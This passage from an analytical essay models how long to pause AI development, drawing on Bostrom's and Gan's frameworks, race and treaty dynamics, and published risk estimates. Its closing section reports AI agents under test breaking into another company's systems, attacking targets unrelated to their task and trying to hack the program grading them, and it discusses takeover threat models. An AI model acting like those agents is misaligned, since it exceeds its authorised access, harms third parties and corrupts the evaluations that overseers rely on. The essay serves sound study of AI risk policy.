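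When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only scheme with the best worst case that the regulator would still want to carry out at every later date. Under another scheme, the regulator might want to change the rules once the company has acted, and a company that expected this could speed up or hold back to influence the change. The speed limit therefore helps protect against the risk that the people in charge won't act on evidence when it comes.

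The regulator still needs to know the probability that the technology is harmful to set the limit, because the worst case covers only how the company learns and what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model gives everyone the same starting probability of harm, and the level the regulator itself would choose comes from ordinary averaging. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), also guards against not knowing how the company learns. The 2026 model can include safety research as a yearly chance that a harmful technology becomes safe, but the regulator would have to know that chance, and its size is what is in dispute about alignment.

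### What averaging would recommend instead

The two learn-first policies from Gan's scenario can show where guarantees and averages differ. One gives up 4.1 percent of five-year services and stays within the cap if productivity is at least the scenario's value. The other gives up 13 percent and stays within the cap if productivity is at least 0.69 times that value. These are the chances of catastrophe at other productivities, recalculated from Gan's formulas.

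| Productivity, relative to the scenario | Full speed | Cheap policy | Expensive policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.69 | 88% | 24% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 46% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 84% | 67% |

If productivity is half what the scenario assumes, the expensive policy fails its guarantee, because its hazard in the final month reaches almost four times the cap. But it still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 94 percent to 22 percent, so a regulator who rejected it for that failure would be making a serious mistake.

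If productivity is equally likely to be half the scenario's value or one and a half times it, a planner who averages the outcomes expects a 24 percent risk from the policy that gives up fewer services and an 11 percent risk from the one that gives up more. That planner would surely give up the additional 9 percent of five-year services for the lower risk. A planner who insists on a guarantee learns only that no rule can meet both requirements at the lower value. The planner must then decide which requirement to loosen, and insisting on a guarantee doesn't help with that choice.

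A planner who averages must average the outcomes, not the productivity, for the same reason as with an uncertain speed of research. The average productivity here equals the scenario's, and at that value the cheap policy leaves an 8 percent risk, a third of the true average risk. A regulator that plans for the lowest productivity it cannot rule out avoids this mistake because it never uses the average.

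Guarantees are most attractive when the planner distrusts its own odds but has good grounds for a limit, or when the rule must be acceptable to people who disagree. People who put very different odds on safety research being weak cannot agree on an average, but they can still agree that productivity is at least 0.69 of some value, and so support the same rule.

### Where to draw the line

One objection to planning for the worst case is that the result depends on which cases the planner includes. If productivity could be zero, no cap below the unprotected hazard of the final model can be guaranteed. A regulator therefore has to rule out productivity below some bound, and the minimum development time is 17.2 months divided by that bound. This is 34 months for a bound of a half, 69 for a quarter and 172, or over 14 years, for a tenth.

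A planner that guarantees a cap must provide for every case it includes, so its plan depends almost entirely on the hardest one. The averaging planner for people alive today had the opposite problem, since the hardest case hardly affected the best launch date. Disagreement about whether alignment might be nearly impossible therefore matters much more under a guarantee than under an average.

"Cannot rule out" also depends on a probability, because almost nothing can be ruled out completely. In practice, a regulator would probably exclude cases it thinks are less than, say, 5 percent likely, which requires at least the lower end of a distribution. Someone who is 90 percent sure that productivity is within a factor of three of the scenario's value, with the remaining 10 percent split evenly between the two ends, would set the lower bound at a third of that value, which requires 52 months. Someone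 with the same central estimate who is 90 percent sure only to within a factor of ten would need 172 months.

For now there is little evidence to settle this. As Gan says, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The scenario's productivity depends on the AI Futures Project's guess of 40 percent. If the group had guessed 50 percent, the same cap would require at least 21.7 months of learning instead of 17.2, and the minimum productivity would be 0.72 of the new, lower estimate.

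The plan also relies on knowing how dangerous each model is, since Gan's regulator is uncertain only about research. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, the estimate of danger would be a weighted average of the assessors' estimates, which is another probability that somebody has to trust. But mistakes about danger matter less than mistakes about productivity, because the required knowledge grows with the logarithm of the hazard. If every model is twice as dangerous as the assessors think, the lab needs one more halving, which takes 2.9 months at the scenario's productivity. If research is half as productive as they think, the lab needs 17 more months.

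## When does waiting itself add danger?

If safety research turns out to be nearly useless, slowing AI development can leave people in more danger than racing. The extra months bring little protection, and throughout them somebody is running AI systems that might escape control.

### Time and steps

Suppose a lab takes ten months to get from one model to the next. Running the current model adds a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the advance itself adds a step hazard of 0.1, however long it takes. The total hazard is 0.2, which means an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. If the lab takes twenty months instead, the accumulated state hazard doubles to 0.2 while the step hazard stays at 0.1, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 26 percent.

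Gan writes the same sum for the whole of development, leaving out safety knowledge:

H = ∫ h(F) · t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Capability F and the hazards h(F) and k(F) are the same as in Gan's model of the risk cap, and t′(F) is the time the lab spends per unit of capability. Only the first integral depends on time, so a slowdown raises it and leaves the second unchanged. Gan takes this accounting from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), who separate risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress.

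To see how much a slowdown could cost, Gan supposes that safety research achieves nothing at all. A rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power then stretches development from 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, from 75 percent to about 80. (At full speed, state and step hazard each make up half of the total.)

The slowdown adds twelve months but raises total state hazard by only 35 percent, from 0.69 to 0.94, because most of the danger is in the late steps, which lengthen relatively little. The rule makes the lab about 2.5 times slower with the same computing power, but computing power keeps growing. When the slowed lab takes its last step, in month 30, it has four times the computing power that the full-speed lab had in month 18, which doubles the speed of its research. Its last step therefore takes only 1.27 times as long as the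 full-speed lab's did. If all the danger were state hazard, the chance of catastrophe would rise to 85 percent, and if it were all step hazard, the slowdown would not change that chance.

Rules that slow development near the end do more harm. Requiring labs to use older models for AI research adds 16.8 points of risk if safety research is useless, because most of the extra months come when the models are most dangerous. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, without changing capability research, adds no risk, and it is the only one of these rules that cannot backfire in this way.

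The 5.4 points apply to an extreme case. The same rule also raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, so it starts to lower risk once that research has about 7 percent of the productivity Gan's scenario assumes. In the model, slowing down therefore adds danger only if safety research is close to worthless.

### A useless pause that lowers risk

Gan also finds a case in which a pause makes people safer although nobody learns anything during it. A lab stops for twelve months at the start of development, when its AI is still fairly harmless. Waiting adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.028, of state hazard. During the pause computing power quadruples, so when the lab resumes, its research runs twice as fast as it would have without the pause. The lab then finishes in about 11 months instead of 18 and spends less time with every later model, which removes 0.201 of state hazard. Total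 state hazard falls by 0.173, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, to about 70 percent.

A steady slowdown adds time at every level, including the dangerous ones, whereas an early pause adds time only at the safest level and shortens the time spent at the others. A late pause loses this advantage, because from month 12.8 onwards waiting adds more hazard than the faster development afterwards can avoid.

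The result also depends on Gan's assumption that step hazard is proportional to the pace of progress, so an advance that takes half as long is twice as dangerous per month but no more dangerous in total. Gan notes, with reference to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, that if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up quickly after a pause could add risk. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, the pause stops helping once taking a step in half the time raises its total danger by about 56 percent. Nobody knows the true figure, but it could easily be that high, since people need time to run tests and notice what has gone wrong.

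The AI Futures Project similarly worries that computing power left unused during an internationally agreed pause could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends. A lab can avoid this by resuming at its old pace. It then loses the benefit of faster development, but a useless twelve-month pause at the start adds only 0.7 points of risk. So a planner who fears a rush after the pause should limit research speed when it ends, and that fear is little reason to shorten the pause.

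### Deaths and cures during the pause

Gan attributes the danger of waiting to the AI itself, while Bostrom considers changes in how many people die from other causes. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they will probably rise. Systems slightly weaker than AGI could guide swarms of armed drones, destabilise politics, raise the stakes enough to start a major war, or spread the ability to make bioweapons. They could also speed up medical progress, but new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world.

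A higher death rate shortens the best pause because fewer people live to see the launch. If the death rate doubles to 5 percent a year, the best pause in the reference case falls from 9.4 years to 4.3, and the risk at launch rises from 19 percent to 32 percent.

The effect is much weaker if safety research progresses quickly at first and then slows down. In Bostrom's version of this scenario, doubling the death rate leaves the best pause at 1.3 years when the initial risk is 50 percent. The first months of research reduce risk so quickly that the death rate would have to reach about 10 percent a year, four times the reference rate, before an earlier launch was better. But at an initial risk of 80 percent, doubling the death rate cuts the best pause from 6.3 years to 1.3. Bostrom tabulates a doubling with his own discounting and risk aversion and calls its effect fairly modest.

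His model includes a death rate but not the causes he lists, so it assumes that a successful launch would stop the extra deaths and that safety research would continue as usual until then. A major war could make both assumptions false, for example by scattering the researchers or putting generals in charge of the launch decision. The risk at launch would then rise along with the death rate, and the right response might be to wait longer. For humanity as a whole, only the added risk of extinction matters, and it works like a rise in Binder's background hazard.

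McAleese adds that waiting can expose people to other dangerous transitions as well as to more years of ordinary risk. Synthetic biology or molecular nanotechnology might mature before there is an aligned superintelligence to protect people from them. A model with a constant yearly hazard cannot represent this change in the order in which dangerous technologies arrive.

Medical progress without AGI has the opposite effect. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year wait would then consist of five years at today's death rate and 45 years at about a tenth of it, with fewer total deaths than ten years at today's rate. This can change the decision before the treatment exists, because people who expect it already expect to live longer.

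In the reference case, a drop in the death rate from 2.5 to 0.25 percent a year after five years would lengthen the best pause from 9.4 years to about 32, with a launch risk of under 2 percent. If the breakthrough is due later than year five but within about 16 years, it is still best to wait for it and launch around year 32. If it is due any later, too many people would die before it came, and the planner should launch after 9.4 years, as it would with no breakthrough. Near the 16-year cutoff, a small change in the forecast can therefore move the launch by more than two decades, although the two plans are about equally good there for people alive today.

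If people are impatient for a better life, the best pause is finite even when the death rate is lower. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the reference pause is 6.7 years at today's death rate. It would be about 14 years if the death rate before launch were as low as the one after it. If there were also no discounting and no improvement in quality of life, launching would offer people no benefit and would never be optimal in the model.

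### How long a rival allows

All of these calculations assume the planner can choose how long to pause, but a country that pauses alone can do so only while it stays ahead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long that is for a leading country whose rival is six months behind. The rival makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for copying what the leader has already discovered.

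If the leader stops, the rival does not catch up in six months. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less and less as the gap shrinks. With a constant speed of own research a, a starting gap G₀ and a share δ closed by copying each month, the catch-up time is

T* = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δ·G₀/a)

Gan follows the AI Futures Project's estimates and sets the catch-up time to 12 months, twice the lead. This requires about 80 percent of the rival's initial progress to come from copying. If the rival relied entirely on its own research at a constant speed, the leader could stop for only six months.

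Whether 12 months is long enough depends on how safety research progresses. In Bostrom's scenario of fast early research, the limit would force the leader to launch after one year instead of 1.3, which would lower expected life by only about 25 years from 1,002. In the reference case, where research is steady, launching after one year instead of 9.4 would lower expected life from 910 years to 752. On the impersonal view, the best pause lasts decades, so no plausible lead would be nearly long enough.

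If only the leader pauses, the rival's systems also remain a source of danger. In Gan's simulations, two countries racing at full speed face an 80 percent chance of a catastrophe from either side. If the leader pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. This result depends on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from both, perhaps with a defensive intervention. If the rival's development instead continues to completion, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 percent to 94 percent.

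Some domestic rules make matters worse. Considering only the leader's own labs, a monthly cap on danger lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65. With a racing rival, the same cap raises the worldwide chance from 80 percent to 97. The cap slows the leader near the end of development, which lets the rival draw almost level, so two countries operate highly dangerous systems at once for longer. A rule that sets minimum shares of computing power for safety research spreads the delay over the whole period, and at its best setting it lowers the worldwide chance to 41 percent. A regulator who ignored the rival could therefore choose a rule that increases the danger it is meant to reduce. (The rival in these simulations follows a set path and never responds to what the leader does.)

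### Why an agreement wears out

If both countries pause, neither loses its position. In Gan's simulations, a joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent if it lasts 12 months, 7 percent if it lasts 24 months and 2.3 percent if it lasts 36 months, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger for both. But either side might cheat, and the growth in computing power that helped the paused lab catch up would help a cheater too. Both countries' AI stays frozen during the pause, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power. At the start, the rival would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year of honest pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months.

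Gan uses a simple game to find when an agreement would stop working. In the example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1, and a secret advance that nobody stops is worth 3.2 to the cheater. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. A country is tempted to cheat unless its chance of getting caught, c, satisfies

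1·c + 3.2·(1 − c) ≤ 2.5

so c has to be at least 32 percent. The less time inspectors have, the more intensively they must look to achieve that chance, and neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. With Gan's inspection costs, the two conditions can hold together only if a cheater needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. That stops being true 18.9 months into the pause.

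| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research, verified by inspectors | 25.5 |
| The rival has as much computing power as the leader | never holds |

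(The planned pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, it would end before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies.)

Verified safety research extends the agreement because it makes cooperation safer, which gives both countries more to lose by cheating. Agreements are hardest to sustain between close rivals. A country six months behind but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, too little time for inspections at the assumed price. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, over three times as long as the agreement lasts in the basic example.

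Gan chose the national payoffs and inspection costs without evidence, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The weakest of these assumptions may be the value of cheating. In Gan's own simulation, a rival that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart after 36 months and still finish first. The game therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because one country could use it to coerce the other.

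Deterrence also fails if the race is too dangerous. Under the scenario's own risks, a race that starts immediately has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather let the rival cheat than restart. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research make a race more survivable. Inspections become too expensive after month 10.4, so the agreement holds for only about four months. Even when inspections deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

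### Bostrom's list of failures

Bostrom ends his paper with fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Four have a rough counterpart in the models:

- People remain exposed for longer to other dangers, which Bostrom represents through the death rate.
- Development continues elsewhere, as it does with Gan's racing rival.
- Parties to an agreement cheat, as they can in Gan's game.
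- Unused computing power and better algorithms accumulate and cause a dangerous rush later. Gan models the computing power and finds that it can lower risk, as long as speed does not make each step much more dangerous.

Bostrom describes the other ten without estimating their probability or size. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters. Campaigners who warn of a disaster that doesn't happen may lose credibility. Regulators may add paperwork that crowds out real safety work, and an exemption for national security may push AI into the military, where fewer people can see what is happening. A recession caused by the pause could make politics more hostile. Enforcing a pause could require a system of control that outlasts its purpose.

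How serious these dangers are depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer pause and use up its own lead, because that needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He thought in early 2026 that any such lead was a few months. A government moratorium could last longer and would create more of the listed dangers. An international ban could reduce the military danger if inspectors could verify it, but it would be the hardest to end because development would have stopped everywhere.

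The last item on the list is a temporary pause that becomes permanent. Bostrom suggests this could happen because people often avoid a small immediate downside much more strongly than a distant one, like a swimmer who has decided to swim but won't step into the cold water. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge may postpone it, and then do the same at the next one. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant developer or an international body could keep delaying.

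Bostrom does not model this danger, but his formula can be used to calculate how large it would have to be to make a pause worse than launching immediately. Suppose a pause either ends at the best date or, with some probability, never ends, leaving people with the 40 years they would ordinarily have left. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the pause is better than launching immediately as long as the probability that it never ends is below the figure in the last column.

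| Initial risk | Expected years if launched now | Expected years with the best pause | Highest acceptable chance that the pause never ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1,120 | 1,121 | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 700 | 910 | 24% |
| 80% | 280 | 818 | 69% |
| 95% | 70 | 787 | 96% |

Someone who puts the initial risk at 20 percent should reject a pause with even a slight chance of becoming permanent, because the best pause lasts only eight months and gains almost nothing. Someone who puts it at 95 percent should accept a pause that will almost certainly never end. On the impersonal view, with a 50 percent initial risk and a 0.1 percent extinction hazard, a pause is worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 47 percent, even if a permanent pause means that humanity never reaches a good long-term future. People who disagree about whether to fear a permanent ban may therefore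 agree about how likely politics is to make a pause permanent, and disagree only about how dangerous an immediate launch would be.

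## Which inputs decide the answer, and what evidence exists for them?

Every pause length in Bostrom's model depends on guesses about today's risk and the speed of safety research, and on a choice about whose interests count. A wrong guess can reduce people's life expectancy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a tenth.

### What a wrong length costs

In the reference case, the best pause of 9.4 years gives 910 expected years of life. Pausing for 20 years loses 11 percent of that, and launching at once loses 23 percent, but any length between about 7 and 12 years is within 1 percent of the best. Near the best date, the loss in years of life is roughly

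½ · (e^(−m0·t*)/m1) · r · (m0 − m1) · (error in years)²

which comes to about 1.4 times the square of the error. A planner who is one year off loses 1.4 expected years, and one who is two years off loses about 6.

Most of the gain from the pause comes early. One year gives a quarter of the gain from the full 9.4 years, and two years give 45 percent. A short pause is therefore still worth having when a longer one isn't possible.

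On the impersonal view, with an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best pause is 38 years, and any pause from 27 to 55 years is nearly as good, within 1 percent of the best. This wide range depends on a smooth risk curve. If alignment takes either one year or thirty, the range disappears, and a pause of intermediate length is among the worst choices.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table shows the effect of changing one input of the reference case while holding the others fixed. It gives the new best pause and the share of the best result that a planner would lose by keeping the old pause (9.4 years for people alive today, 38 years for humanity).

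| Input changed | Best for people alive today | Lost by pausing 9.4 years | Best for humanity | Lost by pausing 38 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.4 years | 0 | 38 years | 0 |
| Initial risk 10% | launch now | 15% | 22 | 0.8% |
| Initial risk 20% | 0.7 | 8% | 29 | 0.3% |
| Initial risk 80% | 13.8 | 4% | 42 | 0.1% |
| Initial risk 95% | 15.5 | 8% | 44 | 0.2% |
| Progress 1% a year | launch now | 13% | 170 | 17% |
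| Progress 5% a year | 8.8 | under 0.1% | 64 | 3% |
| Progress 25% a year | 6.5 | 2% | 17 | 2% |
| Progress 50% a year | 3.9 | 9% | 8 | 3% |

For people alive today, the best length for a pause depends heavily on the initial risk, while the rate of safety progress matters mainly when it is very low or very high. At an initial risk of 50 percent, the best pause is between 8.3 and 9.6 years for any rate of progress from 5 to 15 percent a year. The difference between 1 and 5 percent matters much more, because a pause is only worthwhile above about 2.3 percent.

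On the impersonal view, the rate of progress matters more than the initial risk. A planner for humanity who has the initial risk badly wrong loses less than 1 percent, whereas the best pause ranges from 8 to 170 years depending on the rate of progress. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and slow research is one way this can happen. When progress slows from 5 percent a year to 1 percent, the risk at the best launch for humanity rises from 2 percent to 9 percent.

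Changing the objective moves the answer at least as far as changing either guess. These are the results with the reference risk and rate of progress:

| What the planner values | Best pause | Lost by pausing 9.4 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of people alive today, discounted at 3% | 11.3 years | 0.4% |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 6.7 | 1% |
| Discounted at 5%, with life ten times as good | 2.4 | 16% |
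| Humanity's survival weighted equally with one's own 1,400 years | 16 | 4% |
| Humanity's survival only | 38 | 16% |

A planner who serves people alive today but borrows the 38-year pause loses 38 percent, and no evidence about AI can correct that mistake.

### What a proposed length implies

The formula also runs backwards. Given a pause of T years and a rate of progress r, the initial risk that makes T the best length for people alive today is

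p0 = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r) · e^(rT)

"None" in the table below means that no initial risk, not even 100 percent, makes that length the best. The last column gives the lowest initial risk that could justify the length at any rate of progress.

| Pause | Progress 1% a year | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | Lowest risk at any rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 70% | 34% | 21% | 10% | 7% | 6% |
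| 2 years | 71% | 35% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| 5 years | 73% | 41% | 32% | 33% | none | 29% |
| 10 years | 77% | 53% | 53% | none | none | 51% |
| 20 years | 85% | 89% | none | none | none | 80% |
| 30 years | 94% | none | none | none | none | 94% |

The last column turns around the earlier ceilings on how long a wait each initial risk can justify. Its formula is

lowest p0 = (m0 − m1) · T · e^(1 − m0·T)

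for any T under 40 years.

A two-year pause is compatible with many more beliefs than a twenty-year one. It is best for someone who puts the risk at 23 percent and progress at 10 percent a year, for someone who puts them at 50 and 84 percent, and for someone who puts them at 50 and 2.6 percent. Two years of research would nearly solve the problem only in the second case, where the risk falls to 1.3 percent. In the third case, the pause adds less than two years to an expected 700, and the launch still carries a 47 percent risk.

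Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He gave no number for the risk or for the reduction.

Suppose "greatly" means that two years cut the risk by half. Two years is then the best length for someone who starts at 13 percent, while someone who starts at 50 percent should want about six. If it means a tenfold cut, two years is best for someone who starts at 21 percent, and the person at 50 percent should want just under three. So a person who shares Amodei's optimism about research but thinks the odds are even should ask for a longer delay than he names. (His "even" suggests that he thinks a longer delay would help too. He also proposes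 slowing capability gains without halting training, so the comparison with a pause is loose.)

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply to Amodei's November essay, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI systems helping them.

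The two positions are closer than they sound. In the scenario that Gan built from the AI Futures Project's figures, safety research removes 8.3 percent of the later hazard each month. Stopping at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share of computing power, gives these results:

| Pause at the start | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75% |
| 1 year | 40% |
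| 2 years | 18% |
| 3 years | 8% |
| 4 years | 5% |

Amodei says two years would greatly reduce the risk, and Lifland says the risk would still be far from very small. Both could be right about the same rate of progress. In the scenario, the risk never falls below about 3 percent, because somebody is running the first model throughout the pause. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how small the risk must be before development continues, which depends on the planner's objective. Launching at 18 percent risk can be reasonable for people alive today, but almost never for humanity as a whole.

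Lifland thinks the US lead over China is far too short for the pause he wants, so he wants an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

### Short delays that sound longer

The stated length of a policy can be quite different from how long it delays dangerous AI. Amodei's second essay proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

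Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. If the company kept it up throughout the takeoff, Lifland expects it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. He estimates that delaying one training run by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects his group's model slightly understates this.

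In the reference case, a five-month delay adds about 23 expected years of life, which is a large gain for its length but only 11 percent of what the best pause would bring. That small share is a reason not to treat a 90-day rule as equivalent to the "extra year or two", especially since, in Gan's comparison, a lag on the models used for AI research lowered risk much less than an equally long pause with safety research.

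Voluntary delays may be shorter still. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40 percent of whom worked at leading AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its own research would be. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026), a Hungarian article on the group's work, the typical answer was three months, and the audience expected the company to give up only a third of that lead for safety. In the reference case, a one-month delay is worth under five expected years, about 2 percent of the possible gain. A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence, but this audience was closer to such decisions than most people are.

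### Ten years and longer

The AI Futures Project's Plan A asks for much more. Under the schedule described in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China stop developing new models in 2029, governments hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2030, and they lift the limit only from 2040, once researchers can verify that AI systems are safe. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls the plan a pause of a couple of years. That fits the initial stop, but Bostrom's model uses the delay to superintelligence, which might otherwise arrive around 2030, so the relevant delay would be about ten years.

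A ten-year pause is justified only if the initial risk is at least 51 percent. Qubit reports that members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that misaligned AI literally causes human extinction at 10 to 30 percent. With an initial risk of 30 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the best pause for people alive today is 4.5 years.

This apparent contradiction has several possible explanations. The group fears other disasters besides extinction, including a permanent concentration of power. It may also care about future generations, in which case a 30 percent risk justifies a wait of 33 years and ten years is too short.

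The third possible resolution is that the plan reduces what people lose by waiting. People would go on using AI at the level of top human experts throughout the 2030s, and in the scenario AI does about 85 percent of all work by 2035. If medicine improved enough to raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 76, a ten-year pause would be best even at a 30 percent risk. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. This would be a reason to launch early if the cures require superintelligence, and to pause longer if weaker systems can find them. Semafor's writer leans towards the second possibility, at least for the economy, and argues that today's AI could drive years of growth even if frontier development stopped now.

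The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposes the longest halts. Its researchers say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want an international agreement that could last for decades, even if governments later decide that a shorter halt will do. They also want time to deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.

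A fixed thirty-year pause is best only for someone who puts the initial risk at 94 percent or more and thinks research is very slow. Yudkowsky and Soares hold beliefs of this kind. Preparing for a long halt without committing to one requires far weaker beliefs.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that alignment takes one year and a 10 percent chance that it takes thirty, and researchers learn which after the first year. If an agreement to halt AI could last only one year, people alive today could expect about 1,230 years of life, because the hard case would end in disaster. If it could last thirty, they could expect about 1,298. The longer limit is better unless making a long halt possible adds more than about a 5 percent chance that the halt never ends. So someone who thinks alignment is probably easy can still support the capacity for a long halt, as long as they trust governments to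 end it.

A ban on developing AI would also limit what safety researchers can study, and they may learn faster with more capable assistants, more computing power and better systems to experiment on. If a halt slowed safety progress from 10 percent a year to 1 percent, it would defeat most of its purpose for people alive today. Researchers could perhaps get exemptions for approved experiments, but whether that would be enough depends on what drives the speed of safety research.

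### Estimates of the initial risk

The published numbers for AI risk come from people's judgment, and they describe different events.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives the estimate that sounds most like the model's p0. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, says he believes there is about a 50 percent chance that "we all die" because of the development of smarter-than-human AI. Paul Christiano helped invent the feedback training behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover, rather than of everyone dying, at something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the world will do better, but thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic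 policies.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 because he thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. The AI Futures Project gives a 10 to 30 percent chance of extinction but uses 75 percent in its worked example. Gan treats the 75 percent as the chance of an irreversible loss of human control during a full-speed takeoff.

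Putting each number into the formula, with progress of 10 percent a year, gives the following pauses.

| Estimate | Outcome | Condition | Best for people alive today | Best for humanity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irving, about 50% | Everyone dies | None stated | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| Christiano, about 50% | AI takeover | AI built as fast as possible | 9.4 | 38 |
| AI Futures Project, 10 to 30% | Extinction from misaligned AI | None stated | 0 to 4.5 | 22 to 33 |
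| AI Futures Project, 75% | Loss of control | Full-speed takeoff | 13.2 | 42 |
| Departing Anthropic researcher, over 10% | Everyone dies | Within a decade | 0 or more | 22 or more |

The estimates give pauses of 0 to 13 years for a planner acting for people alive today, and 22 to 42 years for one acting for humanity. A planner for humanity can therefore use them without first deciding whose estimate is right. But none of these pauses is reliable, because none of the estimates is exactly the p0 that the formula requires.

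One mismatch is in the outcome, since a takeover might not kill everyone. If it did so only half the time and the survivors still got very long lives, Christiano's 50 percent estimate would imply a 25 percent risk and a 2.8-year pause. If the survivors were left with the 40 years they have now, the best pause would be 9.2 years, almost the same as if everyone died, because 40 years is little compared with 1,400. What the survivors' lives would be like therefore matters much more here than how many people survive.

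The other mismatch is that the model needs the risk of launching today, with no further research, while an overall estimate like Irving's presumably allows for research done before anyone builds such systems. If a 50 percent estimate already includes five more years of progress at 10 percent a year, the risk of launching today would be about 85 percent, and the best pause, counted from today, would be 14.4 years instead of 9.4 because it includes those five years. Christiano's figure is more useful for the formula because it is conditional on building AI as fast as possible, which avoids most of this problem.

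In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating the risk from AI as a fixed number, like the odds of a dice roll. In his view, the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He therefore asks how people should build AI as well as whether they should.

The models can account for this point by using a separate p0 for each way of building AI. If greater care halved the initial risk in the reference case without taking extra time, it would lower the risk as much as 6.6 years of research. The best pause would shrink from 9.4 years to 2.8, and expected life would rise from 910 years to about 1,065. The objection is a good reason to distrust any single p0, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger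 Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doubts that the same will hold for superintelligence.

These estimates also come from people who chose to work on AI safety or write about it. Qubit notes that 10 to 30 percent is not an extreme position among safety researchers, while the wider scientific community is far from consensus. People tend to enter the field because they already think the risk is high. Averaging their estimates would therefore probably give too high a number, but this bias is no reason to think the true number is near zero.

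### What an incident can show

A recent incident provides some evidence for these judgments. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. Christiano argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome or aim to take over completely.

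The incident is good evidence that current training can produce agents that do harmful things nobody asked for, but it is harder to turn into a probability. If a planner started with Bostrom's seven equally likely risk levels and treated the incident as one failed test of the kind he models, the average risk would rise from 50 percent to 80 percent, and the best fixed pause would lengthen from 9.4 years to 13.9.

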